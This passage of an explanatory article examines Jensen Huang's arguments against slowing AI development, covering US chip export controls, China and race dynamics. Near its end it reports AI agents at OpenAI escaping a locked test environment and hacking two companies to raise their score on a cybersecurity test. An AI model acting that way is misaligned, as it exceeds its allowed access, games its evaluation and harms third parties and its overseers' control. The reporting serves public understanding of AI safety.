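# Jensen Huang's September 2026 call to build AI "as fast as we can"

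## Nvidia, chip export controls and the idea of an AI race

On 18 September 2026 the American broadcaster CBS released part of an interview with Jensen Huang, co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia. CBS News described Nvidia as the world's largest chipmaker in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*. The interviewer asked Huang whether progress in AI should slow down, and whether slowing down might cause the United States to lose ground to China. "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else," Huang answered, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. Days earlier, the heads of several leading AI companies had asked for a slower pace.

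### What Nvidia sells, and what it earns

Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. The company first sold them for video games. Training a modern AI model mostly consists of multiplying very large tables of numbers, which a GPU does far faster than an ordinary processor. Running the finished model takes the same kind of arithmetic, so a developer still needs chips after training ends. For its largest customers, Nvidia now builds whole cabinets of connected chips. The newest, the Vera Rubin NVL72, was shipping in November 2026 to the cloud services of Google, Microsoft and Oracle and to the specialist providers CoreWeave and Nebius, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing.

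Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them) depends heavily on this hardware. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both customers. Google trains its Gemini models on chips of its own design, Amazon also makes its own, and AMD sells a direct competitor. But Google still buys Nvidia systems for its cloud customers, and for most other developers the software makes it hard to leave Nvidia. Engineers have written most AI tools to work first with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so a developer who switches to another chip has to get the same code running, and running fast, on a different platform. *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps* (Ahmed, 2026) lists keeping CUDA relevant among the company's aims.

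Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about double the $57.0 billion of a year earlier. Net income was $65.3 billion, more than half of revenue. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion, which was about 93 percent of revenue according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The biggest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of that, a little over half, secwatch.observer reports. The rest came from smaller AI clouds and from industrial and other business customers, whose spending had nearly tripled in a year.

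Huang therefore has a direct commercial interest in fast building, much of it tied to future sales. Nvidia's supply commitments, roughly what it has promised to pay its suppliers for parts and manufacturing capacity, had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion. Customers have to keep ordering on a very large scale for Nvidia to use all of that supply. A slower pace would almost certainly cost Nvidia money, but the amount is hard to estimate because people would keep using existing models, which also takes chips.

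His stake in China is separate and, for now, smaller. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the same quarter, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which is about 2 percent of revenue. The potential is much larger, since Huang put China's AI market at $50 billion in 2025, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

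Huang may be right about speed, but his saying so is weak evidence because he would have had a strong reason to say it whether or not it was true.

### How the export controls work

US export controls ban sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries or require a license for them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules. It has expanded them "in fits and starts" since October 2022, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The controls are meant to limit how much computing power companies based in China can get to develop and run frontier AI.

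Officials decide which chips count as advanced mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. It runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying by bit length gives the same score for both. The newer B200 scores about 36,000.

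A license is the government's permission for a particular export. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse applications by default, so few exporters are likely to apply. Under "case-by-case" review, they weigh each application on its facts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review on 15 January 2026. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chip can fetch data) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is under both limits, while the B200 is over both.

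The exporter has to meet a string of conditions:

- US customers must not wait longer for their own orders because of the sale.
- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users with ties to China and seven other places.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.

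Only exports from the United States qualify. A sale to China from anywhere else still faces a presumption of denial, and so does a sale to a Chinese company's data center abroad. Sending the chips through the United States let the government collect a 25 percent tariff on them, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains. By spring the government had approved licenses for selected Chinese buyers, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*. In November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments, and Reuters reports that the company gave no reason.

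Buyers can get around such controls in two main ways. In one, a company in a third country such as Singapore or Malaysia buys the chips lawfully, and somebody then moves them to China. US officials suspect the Singapore firm Megaspeed International of having done this. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put the firm on its "no sell" list a month later. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but the suspicion remains unproven.

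The other way is for a Chinese developer to rent chips in a Malaysian data center and use them over the internet. Controls on physical exports do not apply because only data crosses a border. Megaspeed's ordinary business was renting computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. Rep. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, told Congress that renting gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions, and the House has passed his bill to close the gap.

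The Bureau acted first, with a rule in force since 19 November 2026. It requires a license for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, equivalent to about 760 H200 chips. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. Frontier developers train on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the threshold is low enough to cover any serious training run without affecting small customers. The rule also adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for qualifying American companies operating there. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to get a license.

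All that came two months after Huang's interview. On 18 September, Chinese developers could still rent large amounts of Nvidia computing power abroad, and no license requirement had been written specifically for such rentals. The Bureau now makes claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements, but the law firm calls those claims contestable. Any estimate in September of how close China was had to include these rented chips as well as the ones China owned.

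### Race dynamics and two arguments for speed

Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer or country to move faster, and spend less on safety, because rivals might get ahead. Even careful developers can end up in this position. Suppose two companies each want to test a new model for another six months. If only one waits, it loses customers and investors to the other. Each expects the other to release, so both release with less testing than either wanted. Countries face the same problem, but what they fear losing is military or economic power.

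If American companies agreed to slow down, they would relieve the pressure they put on one another but would still face any pressure from China. Proposals for pacing therefore quickly raise the question of China. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities grow, without halting their growth entirely, so that safety research and oversight can keep up. The Free Press Journal reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, asked leading developers to do this shortly before the CBS interview.

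The usual reply to such proposals is the racing argument, the claim that one side must not slow down because a rival would use the time to catch up or overtake. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. A rival is close behind the leader.
2. The rival will not slow down if the leader does.
3. Whoever is first gains a lasting advantage.
4. Therefore the leader must not slow down.

How close the rival is matters a good deal, because a leader can give up part of its lead and still be ahead. Suppose the capability gap (the leader's distance ahead of the next developer or country) is eight months, an invented figure. If the leader stops completely and the rival continues at the leader's old speed, the rival catches up in eight months. If the leader instead slows to three quarters of its old speed, it loses three months of its lead each year, and the rival catches up after two years and eight months.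 A leader with a close rival can therefore still have room to slow down considerably. This calculation assumes that the rival's speed stays the same, so it may overstate or understate how long the leader would stay ahead.

The picture of an AI race is too harsh if the rival depends on the leader. A follower who learns from the leader's published methods, or trains on the answers of the leader's models, has less to copy once the leader slows. A rival might also agree to slow down if each side could check on the other. And export controls give Washington some influence over how fast China can develop AI. Even someone who accepts the picture of a race could conclude that the United States should hold its rival back and use the time for safety, instead of going faster. Some American technology executives want to block chip sales to China altogether, though their stated aim is to keep China from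 gaining ground. Huang opposes a ban because he thinks it would push China to build its own chip industry.

The claim about lasting advantage is harder to assess, because it depends on whether a lead can become permanent. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that America's lead "is not irreversible, it has to be sustained", ABC News reports. That is a fair reason to protect a lead. But if any lead can be lost, it can presumably be won back too, and falling behind for a year would be a temporary setback. The racing argument has its full force only if there is some point after which the follower can never catch up. The usual candidate is AI good enough to speed up its own development. Whether such a point exists, and how near it is, are open questions that people who talk of "winning" tend to skip.

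The case for hurrying also depends on a premise missing from the list, that the rival's victory would be worse than the extra danger hurrying creates. Without that premise, it does not follow that the leader should hurry, even if the rival is close, cannot be stopped and would gain a permanent advantage by coming first. Someone who thinks rushed AI could end in disaster for everybody will see little value in getting there first.

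Another argument for speed is that AI's benefits in medicine, science and ordinary productivity are large, so every year of delay is a year without them. This argument would apply even to a country with no competitors, and the objections to it are different from those to the race argument. Critics can doubt the size of the benefits or hold that the risks of speed outweigh them. They can also point out that pacing restrains the growth of new capabilities, while hospitals and businesses could keep adopting existing models.

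People often treat the racing argument and the argument from benefits as one, and Huang has done so. In July 2026 he told Axios (2026) that "science fiction" about AI should stop influencing policy, because an overreaction could slow adoption and weaken America's competitive edge. Slow adoption would be a loss even if China did not exist, but a competitive edge matters only if there is a competitor. If Beijing signed an agreement to slow down that Washington could verify, the racing argument would lose its second premise, while the argument from benefits would be just as strong.

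The sentence does not show which of them Huang was making on 18 September. CBS had asked about China, and he answered "irrespective of anybody else".

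## 2022 to August 2026: what Huang said about China

In 2022 the Biden administration stopped Nvidia from selling its most advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia designed a processor that met the new limits (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). Several more rounds of rules followed (Covington, 2026, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*). By early 2025 Nvidia's AI chip for China was the H20, a slowed-down relative of the H200. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a license for the H20 too, and sales stopped. Over the next sixteen months Huang talked about China in many interviews.

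### May 2025: export controls as "a failure"

Huang was in Taiwan a month later for Computex, a computer trade show. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025), he said Nvidia had written off about $5.5 billion of H20 inventory and given up another $15 billion of sales.

He told reporters at the show that "the export control was a failure," according to the transcript in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 percent when Joe Biden took office to 50 percent, with Chinese companies supplying the rest.

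Those numbers show Nvidia's losses from the controls. But Washington wanted to limit China's computing power, and Nvidia's market share is a poor measure of that. The verdict also depends on Chinese chips having filled the gap, or being about to. Huang believed this because a data center, unlike a phone, has room for two or four slow chips if one is not enough, and China has cheap power and plenty of land. He did not estimate how much computing power China had gained or lost overall.

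In the Stratechery interview, Huang also gave his fullest early account of why the Chinese market matters to the United States. He was attacking the "AI diffusion rule", a Biden-era plan to ration American AI chips to much of the world, which the Trump administration was abandoning. He said that when more machines run a computing platform, more developers write software for it, which makes the machines more useful and leads more people to buy them. He thought half the world's AI developers were in China, so he estimated that reopening sales to the Persian Gulf states while staying out of China fixed about 10 percent of the problem.

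In May 2025, when the interviewer suggested that the controls assumed one side can win only by putting the other down, Huang agreed and said, "it makes no sense to me. We ought to go faster." He told CBS something similar in September 2026, but in 2025 he was offering speed as an alternative to holding China back, and nobody had asked him whether the United States should slow down for safety.

### July 2025: China's military "can't rely on it"

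On 13 July 2025, CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* broadcast an interview with Huang. Butts's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang brushes off US fears* reports that he was about to fly to China and that American lawmakers had warned him not to meet companies tied to its military or intelligence services. Zakaria asked whether Nvidia's best chips would "turbocharge" Chinese weapons. Huang said there was no need to worry. He argued that China's armed forces would not build on American technology because Washington could cut it off at any time ("They simply can't rely on it"), and that China already had enough supercomputers of its own to do without Nvidia.

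Huang's first reason, that the risk of being cut off would keep China's army away from American chips, is weaker than it sounds. Chips already in a Chinese data center keep working after Washington stops sales, and an army needs to train a model only once to have it. The risk would matter more to a general choosing a weapon that needed a new American part every year. The argument also fits badly with the rest of Huang's case, because Chinese companies face the same risk, as they had learned with the H20 three months earlier. If it keeps the army away from American chips, it should also push away the companies, which are the customers he wants to keep.

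Huang made a stronger argument when Zakaria asked whether bans had spurred China to build its own industry. He pointed to China's recent restrictions on rare earth minerals, which had made American companies rush to find other supplies. He saw no reason Chinese companies would react differently to a shortage of chips.

Zakaria also asked what difference it made who got there first. "In the final analysis, I don't think it does," Huang said. He added that wanting to be the best was part of the American spirit, and that the two countries should compete and "race fast". He also wanted global standards and as much attention to safety as to capability.

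A week later, he said on Chinese state television that China's AI market would advance with or without Nvidia and that, if Nvidia stayed away, "Huawei will find a way," according to a transcript by Geopolitechs (2025). Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. He also said that hardship breeds invention, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had redesigned its R1 model to get the most out of the H20. He told Chinese and American audiences much the same thing, which counts against the suspicion that he tailored his story to each.

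During that trip Huang announced that Washington would license the H20 again. It did so in August, in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. Ma writes that Chinese regulators then reportedly told the country's technology companies not to buy chips Nvidia had designed to fit the American rules. By October Huang put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero. He blamed American policy, but by then both governments were keeping Nvidia out.

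### September to December 2025: from "nanoseconds behind" to "generations ahead"

Huang's best-known remark about the capability gap comes from the investment podcast BG2. In the transcript, published in The Singju Post's *The Future of AI Computing* (2025), he recalls hearing that China could never build AI chips, that it could not manufacture, and that it was two or three years behind. "Come on," he said. "They're nanoseconds behind us." He was talking about chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says China is 'nanoseconds behind' the US in chipmaking* reported. He supported the remark by saying that Chinese engineers work from nine in the morning to nine at night six days a week and that the provinces compete fiercely, but he did not compare any Chinese chip with an American one.

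His host, Brad Gerstner, raised the obvious suspicion that Huang just wanted to sell more chips. Huang replied that wanting the American economy to grow "doesn't make me wrong". That is true but a little beside the point, since the suspicion was about Nvidia's sales.

Early in November the Financial Times quoted him, on the sidelines of its AI conference, as saying that "China is going to win the AI race." A few days before, President Trump had said that no other country would get Nvidia's most advanced chips. According to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO warns 'China is going to win the AI race'* (2025), Huang complained about Western "cynicism", new AI rules in American states and China's energy subsidies for companies using Chinese chips. In a statement posted on X the same day, he instead said that China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI" and that it was vital for America to win "by racing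 ahead and winning developers worldwide". He had earlier used "nanoseconds" to describe China's lag in chips, not in AI as a whole.

On 3 December the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asked him whether America was really losing. "It was a very good headline," he said, and complained that the press had left out the qualifications. He then supplied them. In CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), he describes AI as a cake of five layers and compares the two countries at each one:

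| Layer | United States, according to Huang | China, according to Huang |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Half as much as China, and roughly flat | Twice as much, and rising steeply |
| Chips | "Generations ahead" | Behind, but very good at manufacturing |
| Infrastructure | About three years to build an AI data center | Builds far faster |
| Models | Best models about six months ahead | "Way ahead" on open models |
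| Applications | Most people expect AI to do more harm than good | About 80 percent expect more good than harm |

The open models in the fourth row are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Huang usually calls them "open source".

These are rough figures given on stage, but they are far more useful than the "nanoseconds" because six months is an estimate of the gap in model capability that can be used in calculations. If American developers slowed to three quarters of their old speed and Chinese developers kept advancing at the Americans' old speed, the lead would last two years.

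In the table, chips are also the only layer where the United States is clearly ahead. Huang concluded that America should use its strongest product to win the market while the product is still the best, whereas supporters of export controls would say the lead is a reason to guard the chips. He warned that the lead might not last, saying that Western chip industries were growing by 20 to 30 percent a year while China's had been doubling. At those rates, an industry a tenth the size of its rival would catch up in about five years. Few industries keep doubling for that long, and Huang did not explain why China's would.

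### The case for selling chips to a rival

Across the 2025 transcripts, Huang makes one argument in three parts. The first is that AI researchers in China will build good models whatever Washington does, and that if they build them on Nvidia's chips, those models will run best on Nvidia's chips everywhere else. He concludes that selling to China is a way to keep American hardware as the world's standard, and he compares this to the dollar's position as the standard currency.

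The number of developers at stake matters a good deal, and Huang describes it inconsistently. He told Stratechery that half the world's AI researchers "are Chinese", and pointed out that many of them work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A few answers later, he said the same half were in the Chinese market. On CNN he said they were "in China and Chinese". A Chinese researcher in San Francisco already works on American technology and would continue to under any export rule. The share who would switch to Huawei because of a ban must therefore be smaller than half, though the number could still be very large.

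The second part of the argument is that a ban funds Huawei. With Nvidia gone, Huawei has the world's second-largest computing market almost to itself and can spend the profits on better chips. Gerstner put this most bluntly on the podcast, when he spoke of Huawei's "monopoly profits". At CSIS, Huang made the case using the history of 5G phone networks. He said Huawei, supposedly confined to China by Western policy, grew large on the billion phone users it had to itself there, and then exported its equipment to the countries in China's Belt and Road investment program. He expected the same with AI chips. Customers who build on a platform early find it expensive to leave, so the first supplier tends to stay.

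The last claim is that the ban delays China little or not at all, because China has the electricity, engineers and factories to go ahead anyway.

If all three parts are right, export controls give up a great deal for almost nothing. But the second and third conflict. If China was always going to build a strong chip industry, the ban did not create it and lifting the ban will not stop it. For the ban to have created that industry, Chinese companies must have lacked something only Nvidia could supply, so the controls must have hurt them for at least a few years. Both parts could be true if China would have built the industry eventually and the controls sped it up. That may well be so, but it implies that the controls slowed Chinese developers before they spurred Chinese chipmakers, and Huang has never said how large that slowdown was.

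### The H200 approvals, December 2025 to August 2026

Huang met Trump on the day of the CSIS talk. He also told reporters that Nvidia could not keep selling China weakened chips. "They won't accept that," he said, according to Fortune (2025). Five months earlier, he had described permission to sell the weakened H20 as "very good news".

On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved customers in China. Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* reports that the government would take 25 percent. The formal rule came in January 2026. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", as Huang had been saying since May 2025.

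H200 sales to China started slowly. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, was already saying that China was "rejecting" the chip, according to a note in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). In March, Huang said that Nvidia was starting up H200 production for Chinese buyers, according to a photo caption in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China* reports that in May Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had approved licenses but that the company had "yet to generate any revenue" from them. The first chips shipped in the quarter that ended on 26 July and brought in less than 1 percent of $89 billion in data center revenue, according to TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*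 (2026). Nvidia told investors to assume no revenue from AI computing chips in China in the following quarter.

This was a partial test of Huang's argument, and the result is awkward for him. Washington allowed sales under license, but through July Chinese companies mostly did not buy. His defenders can say that the change came too late, after Huawei had grown for years without competition, and that the license conditions put buyers off. Both explanations are plausible, but it is also plausible that Beijing had decided to stop relying on American chips whatever Washington did, in which case no American sales policy would have kept Chinese developers on Nvidia's platform.

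Huang said in May 2025 that he saw no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China, and in November that there was no diversion. A June 2026 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, on the Senate Banking Committee's website, lists both statements. At CSIS he said that one of Nvidia's data center systems weighs two tons, and joked that he would love to see somebody smuggle it. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three men tied to Super Micro Computer, an Nvidia customer, with smuggling. Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, then asked the Commerce Department to investigate whether Huang's remarks had misled the officials who licensed Nvidia's sales, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026).

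Every smuggled chip makes the controls look leakier, which helps Huang's argument. But buyers who take legal risks to get Nvidia's chips presumably cannot get what they need from Huawei.

### April 2026: Dwarkesh Patel's objections

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned Huang hardest, in an April 2026 interview titled *Jensen Huang*. They spent more than 37 minutes on whether to sell AI chips to China. Patel said he did not know the answer and was playing devil's advocate.

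Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security holes in software that the company would not release it to the public. According to Patel, it had found thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system designed above all to be secure. Anthropic was giving American companies time to repair their software first. Patel argued that they had that time because American labs have more computing power and so reached this level before anyone in China. A Chinese lab that got there first could have used its model to attack instead. Computing power also matters once a model exists, because it limits how many copies can run, and a million copies of an AI hacker are far more dangerous than a thousand.

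Huang answered that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of ordinary computing capacity, and that China had plenty of it. He said China had already passed whatever amount a country needs to become dangerous. He argued that the way to be safe was for American and Chinese researchers to talk and agree on what not to use AI for. He also expected an industry of defensive AI, with thousands of agents watching over each powerful one. He never directly addressed the point about the number of copies.

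Patel then turned to how much computing power China could produce, which some estimates put at only a tenth of what the United States had. Export controls kept China from buying the extreme ultraviolet machines that the most advanced factories use to print very fine circuits, so its chips were stuck at an older generation known as 7 nanometers.

Huang thinks electricity makes up for that. American data centers are short of power, so they need chips that do as much as possible with each watt. China has spare power and empty data centers, so it can connect more of the older chips. He said China's 7-nanometer chips were about as good as Nvidia's Hopper generation, on which developers had trained most of today's models. Patel doubted that China could make enough of them, or enough fast memory for them. Huang replied that Huawei had just had a record year, had shipped "millions" of chips and knew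 how to link them.

Huang's answer about electricity is incomplete, because cheap power can make up for inefficient chips but not for a shortage of chips. His argument therefore also depends on how many chips China can make, and on that he offered little beyond "millions" and Huawei's record year. Later in the conversation he said that the United States had "100x more" computing power than anywhere else, a gap ten times wider than the one Patel had described. He may have been speaking loosely, but a wider gap would make each sale matter more to the buyer. Chips equal to 5 percent of the American total would increase China's computing power by half if America has ten times as much as China, and would multiply it by six if America has a hundred times as much.

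Huang accused Patel of arguing from extremes, as if selling China any chips would mean losing everything. Patel said his argument didn't depend on a threshold, because any extra computing power helps a developer train a better model. Huang wanted Patel to admit in return that any extra sale helps the American technology industry. Both statements are true, and the disagreement is about which effect is larger. Patel asked Huang to set the benefits aside and say whether more computing power for China had at least a potential downside. Huang replied with the downside of giving up the Chinese market. He had come closest to conceding the point a little earlier, when he said, "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?"

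Patel also told Huang that he seemed to be contradicting himself by saying both that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips were better, and that China would do exactly the same without them. Huang saw no contradiction, replying, "In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have." That describes how customers behave, but it doesn't address Patel's follow-up point that a better chip means more computing power and so a better model. Huang said Nvidia's chips were better because they were easier to program, but developers who spend less time struggling with the software also get more done.

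Patel gave two counterexamples to the idea that sales would keep Chinese developers loyal. Tesla and Apple had sold excellent cars and phones in China for years, but Chinese brands had still come to dominate both markets. American labs also switch chips when it suits them, and Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Huang said that computing differs from cars because a driver can change brands overnight, while software ties its users to the hardware underneath, as happened with the x86 processors in most PCs. He said that Anthropic's switching took a lot of work, and that a customer in the Middle East or Africa who downloads a free Chinese model will want it to run well straight away, and will buy Huawei's chips if it runs best on them.

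This is the best part of Huang's case. Few organizations have Anthropic's engineers, and defaults matter. Patel's reply was that Chinese exports would have to compete with Nvidia chips several generations newer. Huang said that the fineness of the circuits counts for less than people think. Between Hopper and Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, better transistors had contributed an improvement of perhaps 75 percent, and the rest of a fiftyfold gain had come from design and software. But this rather undercuts his earlier reassurance. If Blackwell is fifty times better than Hopper, a country that has to make do with Hopper-class chips is a long way behind. (The fiftyfold figure was for energy efficiency, so China's cheap power would soften the blow.)

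Patel compared AI chips to enriched uranium, which has peaceful uses but which no country should send to a rival. Huang called this a "lousy analogy" and said one might as well ban the sale of electricity. "It's a chip that they can make themselves," he said. He cited telecommunications as a precedent, arguing that American policy had driven American equipment makers out of most of the world.

Their underlying disagreement was probably about time. Patel thought the next few years were critical because models with dangerous skills were arriving now, and he thought it was worth delaying China's access to them by even a few months. Huang was thinking about who would supply the world's computers in the decades ahead. He said that if the next few years were critical, that was all the more reason to have every AI model built on American technology. When Patel asked how that would prevent an attack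 by a Chinese model running on American chips, Huang answered, "There's no guarantee either way."

### May to July 2026: "all the chips they need" and "zero possibility"

After traveling to Beijing with Trump in May, Huang told Fox Business that China "obviously has all the chips they need" and therefore did not need Nvidia's. He said Huawei was "flourishing in our absence" and exporting. He added that China had more than enough technology for its own national security, repeating the point he had made on CNN about its military.

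The remark supports Huang's case that selling chips to China does little harm, since more chips would matter little if China already has all it needs. But it also undercuts his main reason for selling, which was to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia, because China would not depend on a supplier it didn't need. Nvidia was close to that situation in the spring of 2026, when its licenses had been approved but had produced no revenue.

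Huang declined to testify at a Senate hearing on AI on 11 June, and Warren criticized him for it in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026).

In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price. Nvidia's shares fell. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration was looking for stolen American technology in Chinese models and might impose sanctions. Hours later Huang told Axios that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use Chinese models. "There's no scenario where China runs U.S. companies off the road," he said. "Zero possibility." He argued that free models would bring in new users, many of whom would later pay for something better, and that all of them would need chips. "Free AI should be great for hardware,"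 he said, acknowledging that Nvidia stood to benefit.

Huang did not accept that a downloaded Chinese model gives Beijing a back door. He argued that a company can run the model in a sealed-off environment and control what it can access, and that outside researchers can inspect an open model and fix its weaknesses. He called learning from another company's model by training on its answers "fundamental to intelligence", but thought companies that broke contracts or violated privacy should face consequences.

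He also wanted Anthropic to offer Mythos to everyone. He argued that holding it back achieved little because open models were available anyway, and that companies should make powerful models safe by testing them and fixing faults quickly. In April he had agreed with Patel that it would be "not good" if Chinese companies found the holes in American software first. He argued for releasing Mythos the same way he argues for selling chips, by saying that a restriction is pointless when the other side has a substitute. The strength of that argument depends on how good the substitute is, which he rarely discusses.

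### Can all of this be true at once?

Within ten months Huang said that China was nanoseconds behind, that it was going to win, that it had all the chips it needed, and that there was "zero possibility" of its running American companies off the road. Most of these remarks can be reconciled because they are about different contests. His November forecast that China would win concerned energy, regulation and public attitudes, and he later presented it as what would happen if the West did not change course. The "zero possibility" remark was about whether cheap Chinese models would put American companies out of business. "All the chips they need" was largely about national security, including whether China's army had enough chips.

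Huang's statements about chips are the exception. In late September 2025 he mocked the idea that China was years behind in making them. Ten weeks later he said America was "generations ahead". The most charitable interpretation is that the first remark was about how fast Chinese engineers could catch up, and the second was about the products on sale that winter. If so, "nanoseconds" was not a measurement of the capability gap, and people who quote it as one are misusing it. But Huang encouraged that misuse by repeating the word in November about AI in general.

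What Huang wanted from Washington changed little over this period. He argued that Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China both when he called the country strong, which he took as evidence that the controls had failed, and when he said it was no threat and its models were nothing to fear. No estimate of China's strength led him to favor a tighter restriction. He did accept some limits on sales. He said at CSIS that adversaries should not get sensitive technology and that American companies should have the best chips first, and he told Patel that nobody was proposing to ship everything to China.

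Huang describes China as already having plenty of chips when the question is whether selling it more would help a rival, and as unable to win when the question is whether Chinese models threaten American companies. Each description makes a restriction look useless. One respectable explanation is that his main argument is about which platform the world's developers will use, and that argument works much the same whether China is six months or six years behind. But the danger of selling chips to China does depend on how strong China is. Huang may be choosing his estimates this way without noticing, either because he sincerely believes in open markets or because his company sells chips.

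Huang did not change his belief that the AI race has no finish line, which separates him from most people who talk about such a race. In July 2025 he said that it did not matter who got there first, in September he called the race "very long term", and in July 2026 he told Axios that it was wrong to think of "a race with an endpoint". The argument for racing depends on a lasting advantage, and the only one Huang describes is the hold that a computing platform has on its developers. Export controls threaten that hold directly. Slower development of frontier AI threatens it much less, because Nvidia could still sell chips and developers could still write for them. By the end of August 2026 he had explained many times why America should sell to China, but hardly ever why American AI companies should not slow down.

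## 12 to 17 September 2026: the call to slow down and Huang's first answers

Huang had to say more about it in September, when the heads of several of those companies themselves asked for a slower pace. An accident at OpenAI two months earlier had prompted their request.

### The July letter

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the open internet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents hacked into at least two companies, Modal Labs and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. He later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development"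 to give society time to prepare.

A week after the disclosure, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in SmarterX). Automated AI development means using AI to build the next AI. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

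The signers wanted the means to slow down but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes tools for use "if it ever becomes necessary". OpenAI's company statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, likewise puts the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

Huang had already dismissed predictions of catastrophe in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, published on 23 July. He called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense", and said the same of the forecast that it would destroy half of American jobs. He thought scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger. He also suggested that some companies raised safety concerns in the hope of "regulations to their advantage". In September he made a similar point about cybersecurity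 at a Goldman Sachs conference: "What better way to create demand than to create a problem." But Huang had said in 2025 that having a motive did not make him wrong, and the same is true of those companies.

### What Amodei asked for

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). The post had well over 100 million views.

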